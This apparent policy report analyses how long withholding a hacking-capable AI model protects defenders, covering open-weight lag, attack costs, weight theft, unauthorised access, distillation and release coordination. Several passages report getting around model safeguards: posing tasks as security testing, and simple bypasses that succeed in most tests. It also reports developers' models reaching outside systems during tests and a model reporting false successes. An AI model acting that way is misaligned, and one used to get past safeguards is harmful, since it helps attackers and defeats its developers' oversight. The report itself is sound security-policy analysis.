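In April, someone with AISI's lag estimate of four to seven months could have added it to Mythos Preview's announcement date and forecast an open-weight equivalent between early August and early November 2026. But Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation. If open-weight models follow the trend without making the same jump, the lag grows by those seven months, and the forecast becomes March to June 2027.

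AISI warned that its measured lag couldn't settle which of these was more likely, because none of the open-weight models it tested had yet had to repeat a jump like the one in April. GLM-5.3's result on ExploitBench fits the first forecast, and its position on Epoch AI's index leaves room for the second. A defender planning for the next large jump would be unwise to count on the extra seven months. But one fast catch-up doesn't establish a rule, especially as Anthropic has no control over when a rival closed model comes out and gives others something to imitate. (See *Does the least cautious developer set the length of the head start?*)

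### What effort and money change

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try to get good results from it, which researchers call *elicitation*. Testers can improve the instructions, give the model better tools or let it work for longer. AISI made no special effort of this kind and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models. An attacker can also retrain an open-weight model or change it in ways that testers usually don't try.

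More tokens help with only some tasks. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 exercises, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) compared models on ten simulated break-ins with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. V4-Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1, an older Z.ai model, but it approached the problems differently, and using both gave better results than using GLM-5.1 alone. Attackers can use every published open-weight model, so a lag estimated from the best single model is probably slightly too long.

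Human help may matter more. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined them into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work, for $20.40. Ament and colleagues had spent around $100,000 on Chrome without getting a working exploit. Their task was much harder, since the attack had to work on the current version, but the contrast shows how much success depends on someone choosing promising flaws for the model.

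The usual comparisons also give each model the same number of attempts or tokens, while an attacker has a budget in money. AISI calculated the following costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| | One run of The Last Ones at the full 100 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

An attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. If each attempt at an attack independently has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 65% of the time. The chance is lower when a model keeps getting stuck at the same step, as GLM-5.2 apparently did in The Last Ones.

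Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, found a similar difference in cost when it tested models on two simulated company networks it had built. One attempt cost $2–3 with a DeepSeek model and $17–46 with a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol available only through Daybreak, so GPT-6 Sol cost roughly 6 to 23 times as much. WIRED reported the tests in November, and these figures come from Mediafax's summary of its article.

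GPT-6 Sol achieved 81% of the goals and DeepSeek 73%. These percentages are averages over two scenarios, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. In the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, GPT-6 Sol achieved 27 of the 31 goals and DeepSeek 21. If both scenarios count equally, DeepSeek must have done slightly better in the easier one, with about 78% compared with GPT-6 Sol's 75%.

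To convert the eight-point gap into a lag in months, Vals would have to find the older closed model that scored 73% on the same networks. DeepSeek's lag would be the time closed models took to improve from 73% to 81%, whether that was a month or a year. The test also used GPT-6 Sol rather than GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, so the gap to the best restricted model may be larger. Vals tested only two networks, and DeepSeek apparently handled one of them as well as its rival did, so the results are stronger evidence about cost than about the lag.

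### From an available model to an attack

Attackers have already used closed frontier models rather than waiting for open-weight models to catch up. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers divided the work into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude they were for legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and said that the group got into a small number of its targets. Claude's results included false successes, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

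The campaign came months before Mythos Preview and relied on a closed model that its developer could monitor. Google has since reported a zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI. One exploit is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and criminals also found zero-days before they had AI.

By June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help them, Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios. But he thought many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs that researchers had seen in real use weren't very good. GLM-5.3 partly removed that obstacle. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and Ament and colleagues met no refusals after describing the task as a security exercise.

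Yet no wave of attacks followed immediately. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) defends an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little had changed more than a month after the release of its weights. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Even with the Firefox exploit, an attacker still has to get victims to visit the web page and then use the stolen files.

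The argument doesn't fully account for the almost five months, from April to August, that Mozilla and other Glasswing members spent fixing flaws with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 came out. A quiet September is therefore consistent with Lambert's view, but also with the head start having worked. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how many of the flaws defenders fixed in those months could have been found and exploited by GLM-5.3.

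Lambert became less confident in October, when so many critical flaws became public that some people called the month "Black October". The affected software included GitLab, a widely used platform for storing code. Reported hacks also increased. But disclosures would also rise if defenders were searching harder, and Lambert doesn't show that attackers used GLM-5.3 in any of the hacks. Two months may also be too short for criminals to have changed their methods, so the harm may still come.

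### What states may have in private

All these lags compare models that outsiders can test. A government with its own researchers and computing power has no reason to publish its best hacking model, and companies usually have new models for some time before releasing them. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, argued in the Axios article *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China may well have private models that are "really, really good", and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise.

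In June David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, estimated that America led China by six to nine months. That is slightly longer than AISI's estimate for hacking, but Sacks could judge private Chinese models only from what American intelligence had learned about them, so the lead could be shorter. It could also be longer, because American laboratories may have stronger models that they have not released, as Alex Zenla, a co-founder of the security company Edera, notes.

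A private model would probably help a well-funded intelligence agency less than an open-weight one helps a criminal gang. Such agencies already employ people who can find zero-days, so AI mainly lets them search more software and attack more targets at once. They also have more reason to keep an exploit secret for longer. For defenders who worry mostly about criminals, the public lag is a reasonable guide to how long they have. A power company or a defence ministry has to consider that some of its attackers may have had a comparable model before GLM-5.3, or even before Project Glasswing began.

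## Can leaks, theft or misuse end the head start early?

The lags in the previous section apply to attackers who wait for somebody else to train and publish a comparable model. An attacker can also steal the model, use it through somebody else's access, train another model on its answers, or steal the list of flaws it has found. A group outside Project Glasswing reportedly used Mythos Preview on the very day Anthropic announced it. How much such a loss shortens the head start depends on what the outsider gains and whether the developer can take it back:

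| What gets out | What the outsider gains | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model's weights | The whole model, with nobody watching | No |
| Access to the hosted model | Use of the model until somebody notices | Yes, but the outsider keeps any flaws already found |
| Answers, as training material for another model | A partial imitation | No, but it can block further copying |
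| A list of unpatched flaws | Targets, even without a good model | Only by getting the flaws patched and the patches installed |

### Stolen weights

James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a developer can't recall a model's *weights*, or parameters, once outsiders have them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and pass the model to others. Running a stolen model is cheap compared with training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

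RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 should stop most professional hackers who aren't trying very hard, SL3 criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and SL4 most ordinary operations by leading state hackers. SL5 is meant to stop the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND considered reaching it "currently not possible".

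Security Level 5 (SL5) remains a goal in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It is designed to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The design keeps the model weights on a network with no connection to the outside world.

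Early-access partners need to reach the model over the internet. RAND thought that standard methods and off-the-shelf products couldn't protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A model that defenders can use is therefore probably easier to steal than one its developer keeps to itself.

One partial solution is to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while its answers are only text. Copying two terabytes takes less than two days at 100 megabits per second, but about six months at one megabit per second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

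Developers say little about which security level they have reached. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave only a personal estimate because the laboratories' levels aren't public. Anthropic has used its own "ASL-3" standard since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The standard is meant to stop non-state attackers from stealing weights, according to ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic narrowed the standard that same month to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026).

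Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version requires protection against insiders, and its recommendations for the whole industry mention SL4, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though recommending SL4 doesn't amount to a claim that Anthropic meets it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

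The policy also sets no threshold for hacking skill, so a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview doesn't automatically trigger stronger protection for its weights. Hacking skill still influenced Anthropic's decisions on weight security, according to rud.is (2026), a security blog that reviewed the company's August risk report. In an earlier report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admits to errors in its security processes. It didn't consider them a significant safety risk for this model, but says the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

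OpenAI tightened its security in August, when it could no longer rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" and a pause in internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It doesn't name a RAND security level, so outsiders can't tell which attackers these measures would stop.

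Mythos Preview's weights are probably fairly safe from ordinary criminals but much less safe from a major intelligence service. A service that stole them would have little reason to reveal it. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of such operations, so the lack of a known theft would be weak evidence that the weights are secure.

The best model to steal may be one that no defender uses. In August Anthropic said it had a stronger internal model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, Axios reported. A state that stole it could have better tools than Glasswing's members. Spies might also steal research ideas, some of which can leak in a short conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). They would still have to train a model using those ideas, so the theft would shorten the head start but not end it immediately.

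### Unauthorised use of a hosted model

The best-documented breach so far involves access to Mythos Preview, not its weights. In April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using the model since 7 April (summarised in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). One member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where to find the model partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

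According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration and said it was only exploring. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*), and said it had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected (The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*).

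Bloomberg reported about two weeks after the announcement that the group still had access to the model but hadn't used it for attacks. A developer can revoke unauthorized access only after noticing it. Two weeks is long enough to find serious flaws, and a criminal group with the same access could still have used them after Anthropic revoked its access.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model. His explanation of the leak is plausible, although the access reportedly came through Anthropic's contractor rather than a partner. His conclusion about China is a guess, because one group getting lucky with a contractor's account is little evidence of what a foreign government has done.

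Before officially announcing the model, Anthropic exposed details of it in a publicly accessible database, which let Fortune reveal that it existed. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) described the leak in March. The leak gave nobody access to the model, but attackers and rival developers learned about it before the announcement.

A longer lapse also involved contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse concerned biological weapons rather than hacking, but it shows that a gap in the safeguards for one group of users can last eleven months, even at a company that takes safeguards seriously.

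People with legitimate accounts can misuse them too. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the misuse it had detected between December 2025 and August 2026 and found cases involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging, but Anthropic may have missed some misuse. OpenAI tested Astra with requests designed to get around its safeguards, and the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one in twelve for OpenAI's other safeguards to catch. An attacker can keep trying, though each attempt gives the company another chance to detect the misuse.

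Models can also cause trouble without an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that some developers' own models reached outside systems during security tests in 2026.

### Copying a model through its answers

*Distillation* means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can do the same with somebody else's model without access to its weights.

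On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to the report, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

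Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its post includes no reply from the three companies and no data that outsiders could check. Anthropic also uses the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back its competitors. Fortune (2026) noted that distillation is so common that the line between copying and standard industry practice isn't always clear.

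The security head start depends more on whether copying a model also copies its hacking skill. The three campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, and Anthropic doesn't mention hacking. But Anthropic regards Mythos Preview's hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in such areas, so a company that copies Claude's coding ability may get some of the hacking skill too.

According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Claude Fable. That would fit K3's uneven results. It did fairly well in a simulated network attack, which depends heavily on planning and using tools, but completed no exploits.

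But K3's failure may just reflect how hard exploits were for open-weight models last summer, since GLM-5.2 completed none in the same evaluation either. A few weeks later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Anthropic did not name GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, in February. Z.ai either trained that skill itself or copied it from some other source, so the evidence doesn't show that distillation was necessary for catching up.

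Withholding a model makes it harder to distill. To collect answers from Mythos Preview, a competitor would need the help of somebody with access, and thousands of fraudulent accounts don't help if the developer approves each organisation by hand. The public Fable models are easier to reach, but they block most requests whose answers would teach a model to write exploits. Distillation is therefore more likely to help competitors catch up in general ability than to give them the withheld skills directly.

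### Lists of unpatched flaws

An attacker who steals a list of serious, unpatched flaws doesn't need to find them. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker with Claude Opus 4.6 takes about four and a half weeks on average to find a flaw, and a stolen list saves that time for every flaw on it. If the list also contains working exploits, the attacker can attack immediately.

Early-access programmes create many records of unpatched flaws, since most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers still have no known patch. Details of a single flaw can be stored in Anthropic's systems, at the outside firm that checked it and in the maintainer's inbox. OpenAI has held such details too. On 1 September it was still reporting the two previously unknown V8 flaws that Astra had used in testing.

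Glasswing's members keep their own records of what they find. Sharing these records can prevent two companies from searching the same code, but each additional copy must be protected. The Mythos conversations that Anthropic stores may also contain the findings, and the clearinghouse Gold Eagle could collect reports from several developers in one place.

Even intelligence agencies have failed to protect their secrets. RAND lists several American agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used a hacking tool leaked from the National Security Agency to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many users hadn't installed it.

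A stolen list of flaws loses value as people install patches, but attackers can keep using stolen model weights to find new flaws. The best way to protect the list is therefore to keep it short. A developer could search for flaws only as fast as others can fix them, or delete details that nobody needs any more. This is another reason to worry about Anthropic's growing backlog, since each unpatched report must be kept secret.

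### How many partners are too many?

Each new partner can repair software that others can't, and each is another place from which access or findings can leak. Suppose every partner has a chance $p$ of a serious compromise in a given year, and these events are independent. With $n$ partners, the chance of at least one compromise is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.5%, this comes to about 22% for Glasswing's original 50 or so members and 63% for the roughly 200 it had after June. The result depends heavily on $p$:

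| Yearly chance for each partner | At least one compromise among 50 | At least one among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 64% | 98% |

Nobody has measured $p$, and the 0.5% is only an illustration. A bank with a large security team surely doesn't have the same risk as a volunteer who maintains a software library at home. Attackers will also try harder once they know who has access.

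The partners' risks are linked because many of them use the same cloud companies, login services and contractors, so one breach could expose dozens of partners together. For the same $p$, these shared weaknesses make it less likely that anything leaks in a given year, but make a leak worse if it happens. The calculation also leaves out the developer and its contractors, where the reported April breach began.

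The length of the head start matters as much as the number of partners. If each partner has a 0.5% chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 10% for 50 partners and 34% for 200 over five months, roughly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A short head start therefore offsets some of the added risk of admitting more defenders.

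Admitting another partner, such as a hospital group, hardly affects the risk of weight theft, because partners never receive the weights. It mostly adds the risk of unauthorised use, which the developer can stop, and the risk that findings about the partner's own software will leak. Such a leak would hurt the partner but wouldn't give attackers the model.

Partners differ enormously in how much they repair. Microsoft and Google accounted for most of the increase in disclosures that Mosk found, so a programme with a few large companies would already get much of that benefit. But neither company can fix the software inside a hospital scanner or a power station. Including a manufacturer that can seems worth a small extra risk of a leak, if the developer can contain the leak and the manufacturer has the staff to make the repairs.

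## Does the least cautious developer set the length of the head start?

An attacker may not need to steal or misuse a withheld model if another developer sells or publishes one that is just as good. The objection to early access is that a cautious developer therefore can't protect defenders for longer than its fastest rival allows. The length of the head start depends partly on how far behind the least cautious developer is, so the usual form of the objection, that this developer decides for everyone, is nearly right but incomplete.

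### The minimum rule

Suppose a leading developer gives a new model to selected defenders on day 0. Developer $i$ reaches the same level of capability $L_i$ days later and holds its model back for another $H_i$ days before releasing it. The head start then lasts

$$T=\min_i\,(L_i+H_i)$$

days. The leader is one of the developers in the formula, with $L=0$. Here is an invented example:

| Developer | Reaches the capability on day | Holds the model for | Releases on day |
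|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0 | 180 days | 180 |
| Rival A | 10 | 6 days | 16 |
| Rival B | 20 | 200 days | 220 |
| Open-weight developer C | 150 | 0 days | 150 |

The head start ends on day 16, when A releases its model. The leader's remaining 164 days of waiting don't help defenders, and waiting a whole year wouldn't either. C is the least cautious developer, since it publishes its model as soon as it can, but it is too far behind to set the length of the head start here. If A agreed to hold its model for 180 days, the head start would last until C published on day 150, and longer waits by A or the leader wouldn't extend it.

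The number of developers matters too, even if they are all equally cautious. Suppose each one's release date follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $m$ days. The chance that a given developer hasn't released its model by day $t$ is $e^{-t/m}$. If the dates are independent, the chance that none of $n$ developers has done so is

$$P(T>t)=\left(e^{-t/m}\right)^n=e^{-nt/m}$$

The time until the first release also follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of $m/n$, where $m$ is the average time a developer takes to release and $n$ is the number of developers. If $m$ is 180 days, the first release comes after an average of 60 days with three developers and 30 days with six.

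A leader that plans to release its own model on day $W$ can therefore expect a head start of

$$\frac{m}{n}\left(1-e^{-nW/m}\right)$$

where $n$ now counts only its rivals. With five rivals and a mean of 180 days, a leader that holds its model for 60 days gives defenders about 29 days on average. If it holds the model for 168 days, the best window in Landolt and colleagues' game with a single laboratory, defenders get about 36. The leader gives up another 108 days of sales, and defenders gain less than a week.

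These numbers are probably too pessimistic for a leader that is far ahead. The exponential distribution makes a release most likely in the first few days, which is reasonable if rivals already have a comparable model. If all five rivals need 120 days to catch up and then wait another 60 on average, the first release comes on about day 132. Release dates also aren't independent. If developers are all waiting for the same thing, such as better safeguards, their releases will cluster and the first will come later than $m/n$.

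### Who released what after 7 April?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that day that it went to paying subscribers, of whom ChatGPT had more than 50 million. An attacker therefore needed only a subscription to use the model. OpenAI gave other companies' software access on 24 April and updated its safety report that day to describe the additional safeguards for that use (OpenAI, 2026).

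OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on day 16, but it had held the model back for at least a while, since nearly 200 partners had already tried it on real work. It may well have had the model before 7 April. Outsiders can see only the sum $L+H$, which can be the same for a careless developer that has just caught up and a more careful one that caught up weeks earlier. The release came six weeks after GPT-5.4, and Goldman sees this pace as a sign of fierce competition for business customers.

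GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview on some tests but not others. On AISI's simulated company network, it did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, but not as well as the later one. It solved five of AISI's six longest hacking exercises every time within the usual token limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. But Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was much weaker at developing exploits than the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing's members received.

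GPT-5.5 also had safeguards that blocked requests for exploits by default. Even for vetted defenders, OpenAI blocked requests to steal passwords, deploy malware, avoid detection or attack other people's systems. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, but an attacker would have had to pass OpenAI's vetting or use a defender's account to access it.

Anthropic's own Fable 5 followed on 9 June, day 63. It was the first public release whose underlying model was at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, came out the same day. In Irregular's test of whole attacks, it completed 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic called Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at such tasks.

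The first comparable model without effective safeguards was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in late August. The sequence was therefore:

| Date | Release | What an attacker could get |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April, day 0 | Mythos Preview, to selected defenders | Nothing without a member's access |
| 23 April, day 16 | GPT-5.5, to paying subscribers | Similar skill at attacking a simulated network, less skill at writing exploits, with safeguards in the way |
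| 9 June, day 63 | Fable 5, to the public | A slightly stronger underlying model than Mythos Preview, with safeguards in the way |
| About 28 August, day 143 | GLM-5.3, as open weights | Nearly the same skill at writing exploits in one test, with safeguards that are easy to get around |

The minimum rule gives a head start of 16, 63 or 143 days, depending on what counts as a comparable release. If a release counts when the model matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits, regardless of its safeguards, Anthropic ended the head start on day 63.

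### A different end for each attacker

The head start doesn't end on the same day for every attacker. For attacker $a$, it lasts

$$T_a=\min_{i\in S_a}(L_i+H_i)$$

where $S_a$ contains only the releases that this attacker can actually use. A criminal who gives up when a model refuses had to wait for GLM-5.3. A skilled group that can disguise its requests and replace blocked accounts may have been able to use Fable 5 on day 63, or GPT-5.5 on day 16 for attacks that don't require difficult exploits.

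A release with safeguards therefore shortens defenders' head start against some attackers but does not end it against all of them. It is hard to say how many attackers the safeguards stop, though refusals and account monitoring probably stop most casual ones.

Commey makes the related point that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. In his mathematical model, which assumes that the time needed to find a substitute is exponentially distributed, a restriction gives attackers an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. After 23 April, a criminal could try to trick GPT-5.5 into writing exploits, while a hospital's security team would normally ask OpenAI for permission and wait. A leading developer that keeps withholding its model after a rival's release may therefore delay honest users more than skilled attackers.

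That isn't enough to justify a release, as Commey also says. Many people might misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't bother to find a substitute, and some of the harm they caused would be irreversible.

### Is the fastest rival careless?

Developers sometimes delay a release without any agreement. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra in August because of its hacking abilities, and Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for the same reason. Fear of lawsuits or a damaged reputation may have contributed, though neither delay proves it. These fears should affect a company that sells a hosted model to banks and hospitals more than one that releases open weights. Attackers can run a downloaded model in private, so a victim may never learn which model the attacker used, let alone win a case against a developer in another country.

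A rival may also release early because it expects that to do more good. OpenAI wanted to give access to far more defenders than the 50 or so members of Glasswing. The minimum rule doesn't account for this, because it measures only the length of the head start. A 60-day head start for 50 organisations may protect fewer people than a 30-day head start for 5,000, depending on which organisations they are and what they can repair.

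OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 therefore isn't good evidence of recklessness, but it still shortened defenders' head start over some attackers.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer cared only about the public interest, the first release would tend to come too early. This is because when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the member with the most optimistic view of it decides for the rest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

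In their model, the action has a true value $V^*$ for the common good. Each of $N$ agents estimates this value with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability $p$ of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose releasing a dangerous model today has a true value of −1, and developers' estimates of that value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has a 16% chance of overestimating the value enough to release the model. The chance that at least one releases it is 29% with two developers, 50% with four and 82% with ten, even though none of them is greedy or biased towards release.

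One historical example from Bostrom and colleagues resembles the dispute over early access. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb but thought nuclear secrecy did more harm.

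An agent that knows about the curse can allow for it by asking, before it acts, what it would believe if it knew its own estimate was the highest. In one worked example, where half of all such actions are beneficial, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four to 1. A developer usually can't calculate its threshold, because it doesn't know how many others are holding back a comparable model. But in April 2026 OpenAI knew of one such developer, since Anthropic had publicly explained why it was withholding Mythos Preview. That should have made OpenAI somewhat less confident that a release was safe, although OpenAI could reply that its own model was weaker at writing exploits and had safeguards.

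The model fits AI developers imperfectly. They have commercial reasons to release early, which probably makes the real problem worse than the curse alone would. But when developers all read the same test results, their errors aren't independent, so one of them is less likely to be far more optimistic than the rest. The curse is also milder when a release can be reversed. The US government suspended access to Fable 5 after its release, but nobody could do that with GLM-5.3.

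*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay from an online discussion forum, argues that people who acted alone have often done great good, citing Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. It warns that a general rule of conformity would slow progress, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a rule might not have improved history overall. But the essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where the possible harm is widely understood. A model that can write exploits seems to fall at least partly under that exception. The essay also calls for arguments about specific harms, which is still reasonable in this case, and developers can provide them by testing which attacks a model makes easier.

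Conformity wouldn't necessarily favour caution, either. In April 2026 AI companies normally released their best models soon after finishing them, and Anthropic was the exception. If the developers had voted on GPT-5.5, a majority might well have chosen to release it with safeguards.

### Who could make everyone wait?

Any remedy has to increase $L+H$ for the developer that would otherwise release first, so it helps to ask which developers each proposal binds.

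**Common release thresholds** would bind the companies that adopt them. Many developers already have a *frontier safety policy*, in which the company says what it will do if a model becomes dangerous in a specified way. Governments and companies made such policies standard at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by April 2026 nearly all the policies covered hacking, according to James Zhang's thesis. But each company chooses its own thresholds. Landolt and colleagues add that the policies only cover whether to deploy a model, not how long defenders should have it first.

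A common threshold would also need a common test. A threshold of three successful takeovers of AISI's network in ten attempts would have covered both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, while a high enough threshold on ExploitBench would have covered only Mythos Preview. Companies with a model close to the threshold would have a strong interest in which test the others chose.

**Government testing before release** could solve part of this problem, since one tester can apply the same tests to every developer. The tester would still need the version that the developer will release, because the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested gave different results. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that today's tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A good result would therefore be a weak reason to end a head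 start early.

Testing delays a release only if somebody is willing and able to act on the results. AISI used its results on Mythos Preview mainly to advise organisations on how to protect themselves. Zhang finds that laws addressing hacking and weapons risks have mostly required developers to be open about their safety work, without prescribing particular technical measures, and cites California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act as examples of transparency rules. The suspension of Fable 5 shows that the US government can go further with an American company.

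Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. They include the American developers most likely to match a leading developer within weeks. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might catch a careless release, but these measures don't commit the companies to a common waiting period. The accord is also voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

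**Proposals to pace development** would change $L$ as well as $H$. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

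If every developer works at half speed, a rival that was 30 days behind will need 60 days to catch up, and defenders gain a month. If only the leader slows down, its rivals catch up sooner, and the next head start may be shorter or not happen at all. Outside evaluators could help each company check that the others are keeping an agreement to slow down, though evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves.

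Competitors have waited for one another before. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they had discussed the risks. Bostrom and colleagues note that the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work. The microbiologists gave up some months of research, but an AI company that waits also gives up sales and may lose customers permanently. Competition law may restrict what rival companies can agree to without government involvement.

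**Rules for open-weight developers abroad** are the hardest to obtain. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone follows national law, the same problem reappears between countries, because the country that views an action most favourably will allow it. An American rule wouldn't bind Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek. Zhang adds that governments recognise limits on open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for imposing them, and that competitive and geopolitical pressure discourages individual developers from holding back.

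The dates from 2026 give a rough idea of what an agreement among American companies alone could have achieved. If it had prevented the releases of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the head start would have lasted until about day 143, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. That is 80 days longer than if the head start ended with Fable 5's release, and 127 days longer than if it ended with GPT-5.5's. Waiting beyond day 143 would have gained little, at least in the skills where GLM-5.3 had caught up. Even Landolt and colleagues' 168-day window would have run 25 days past that point.

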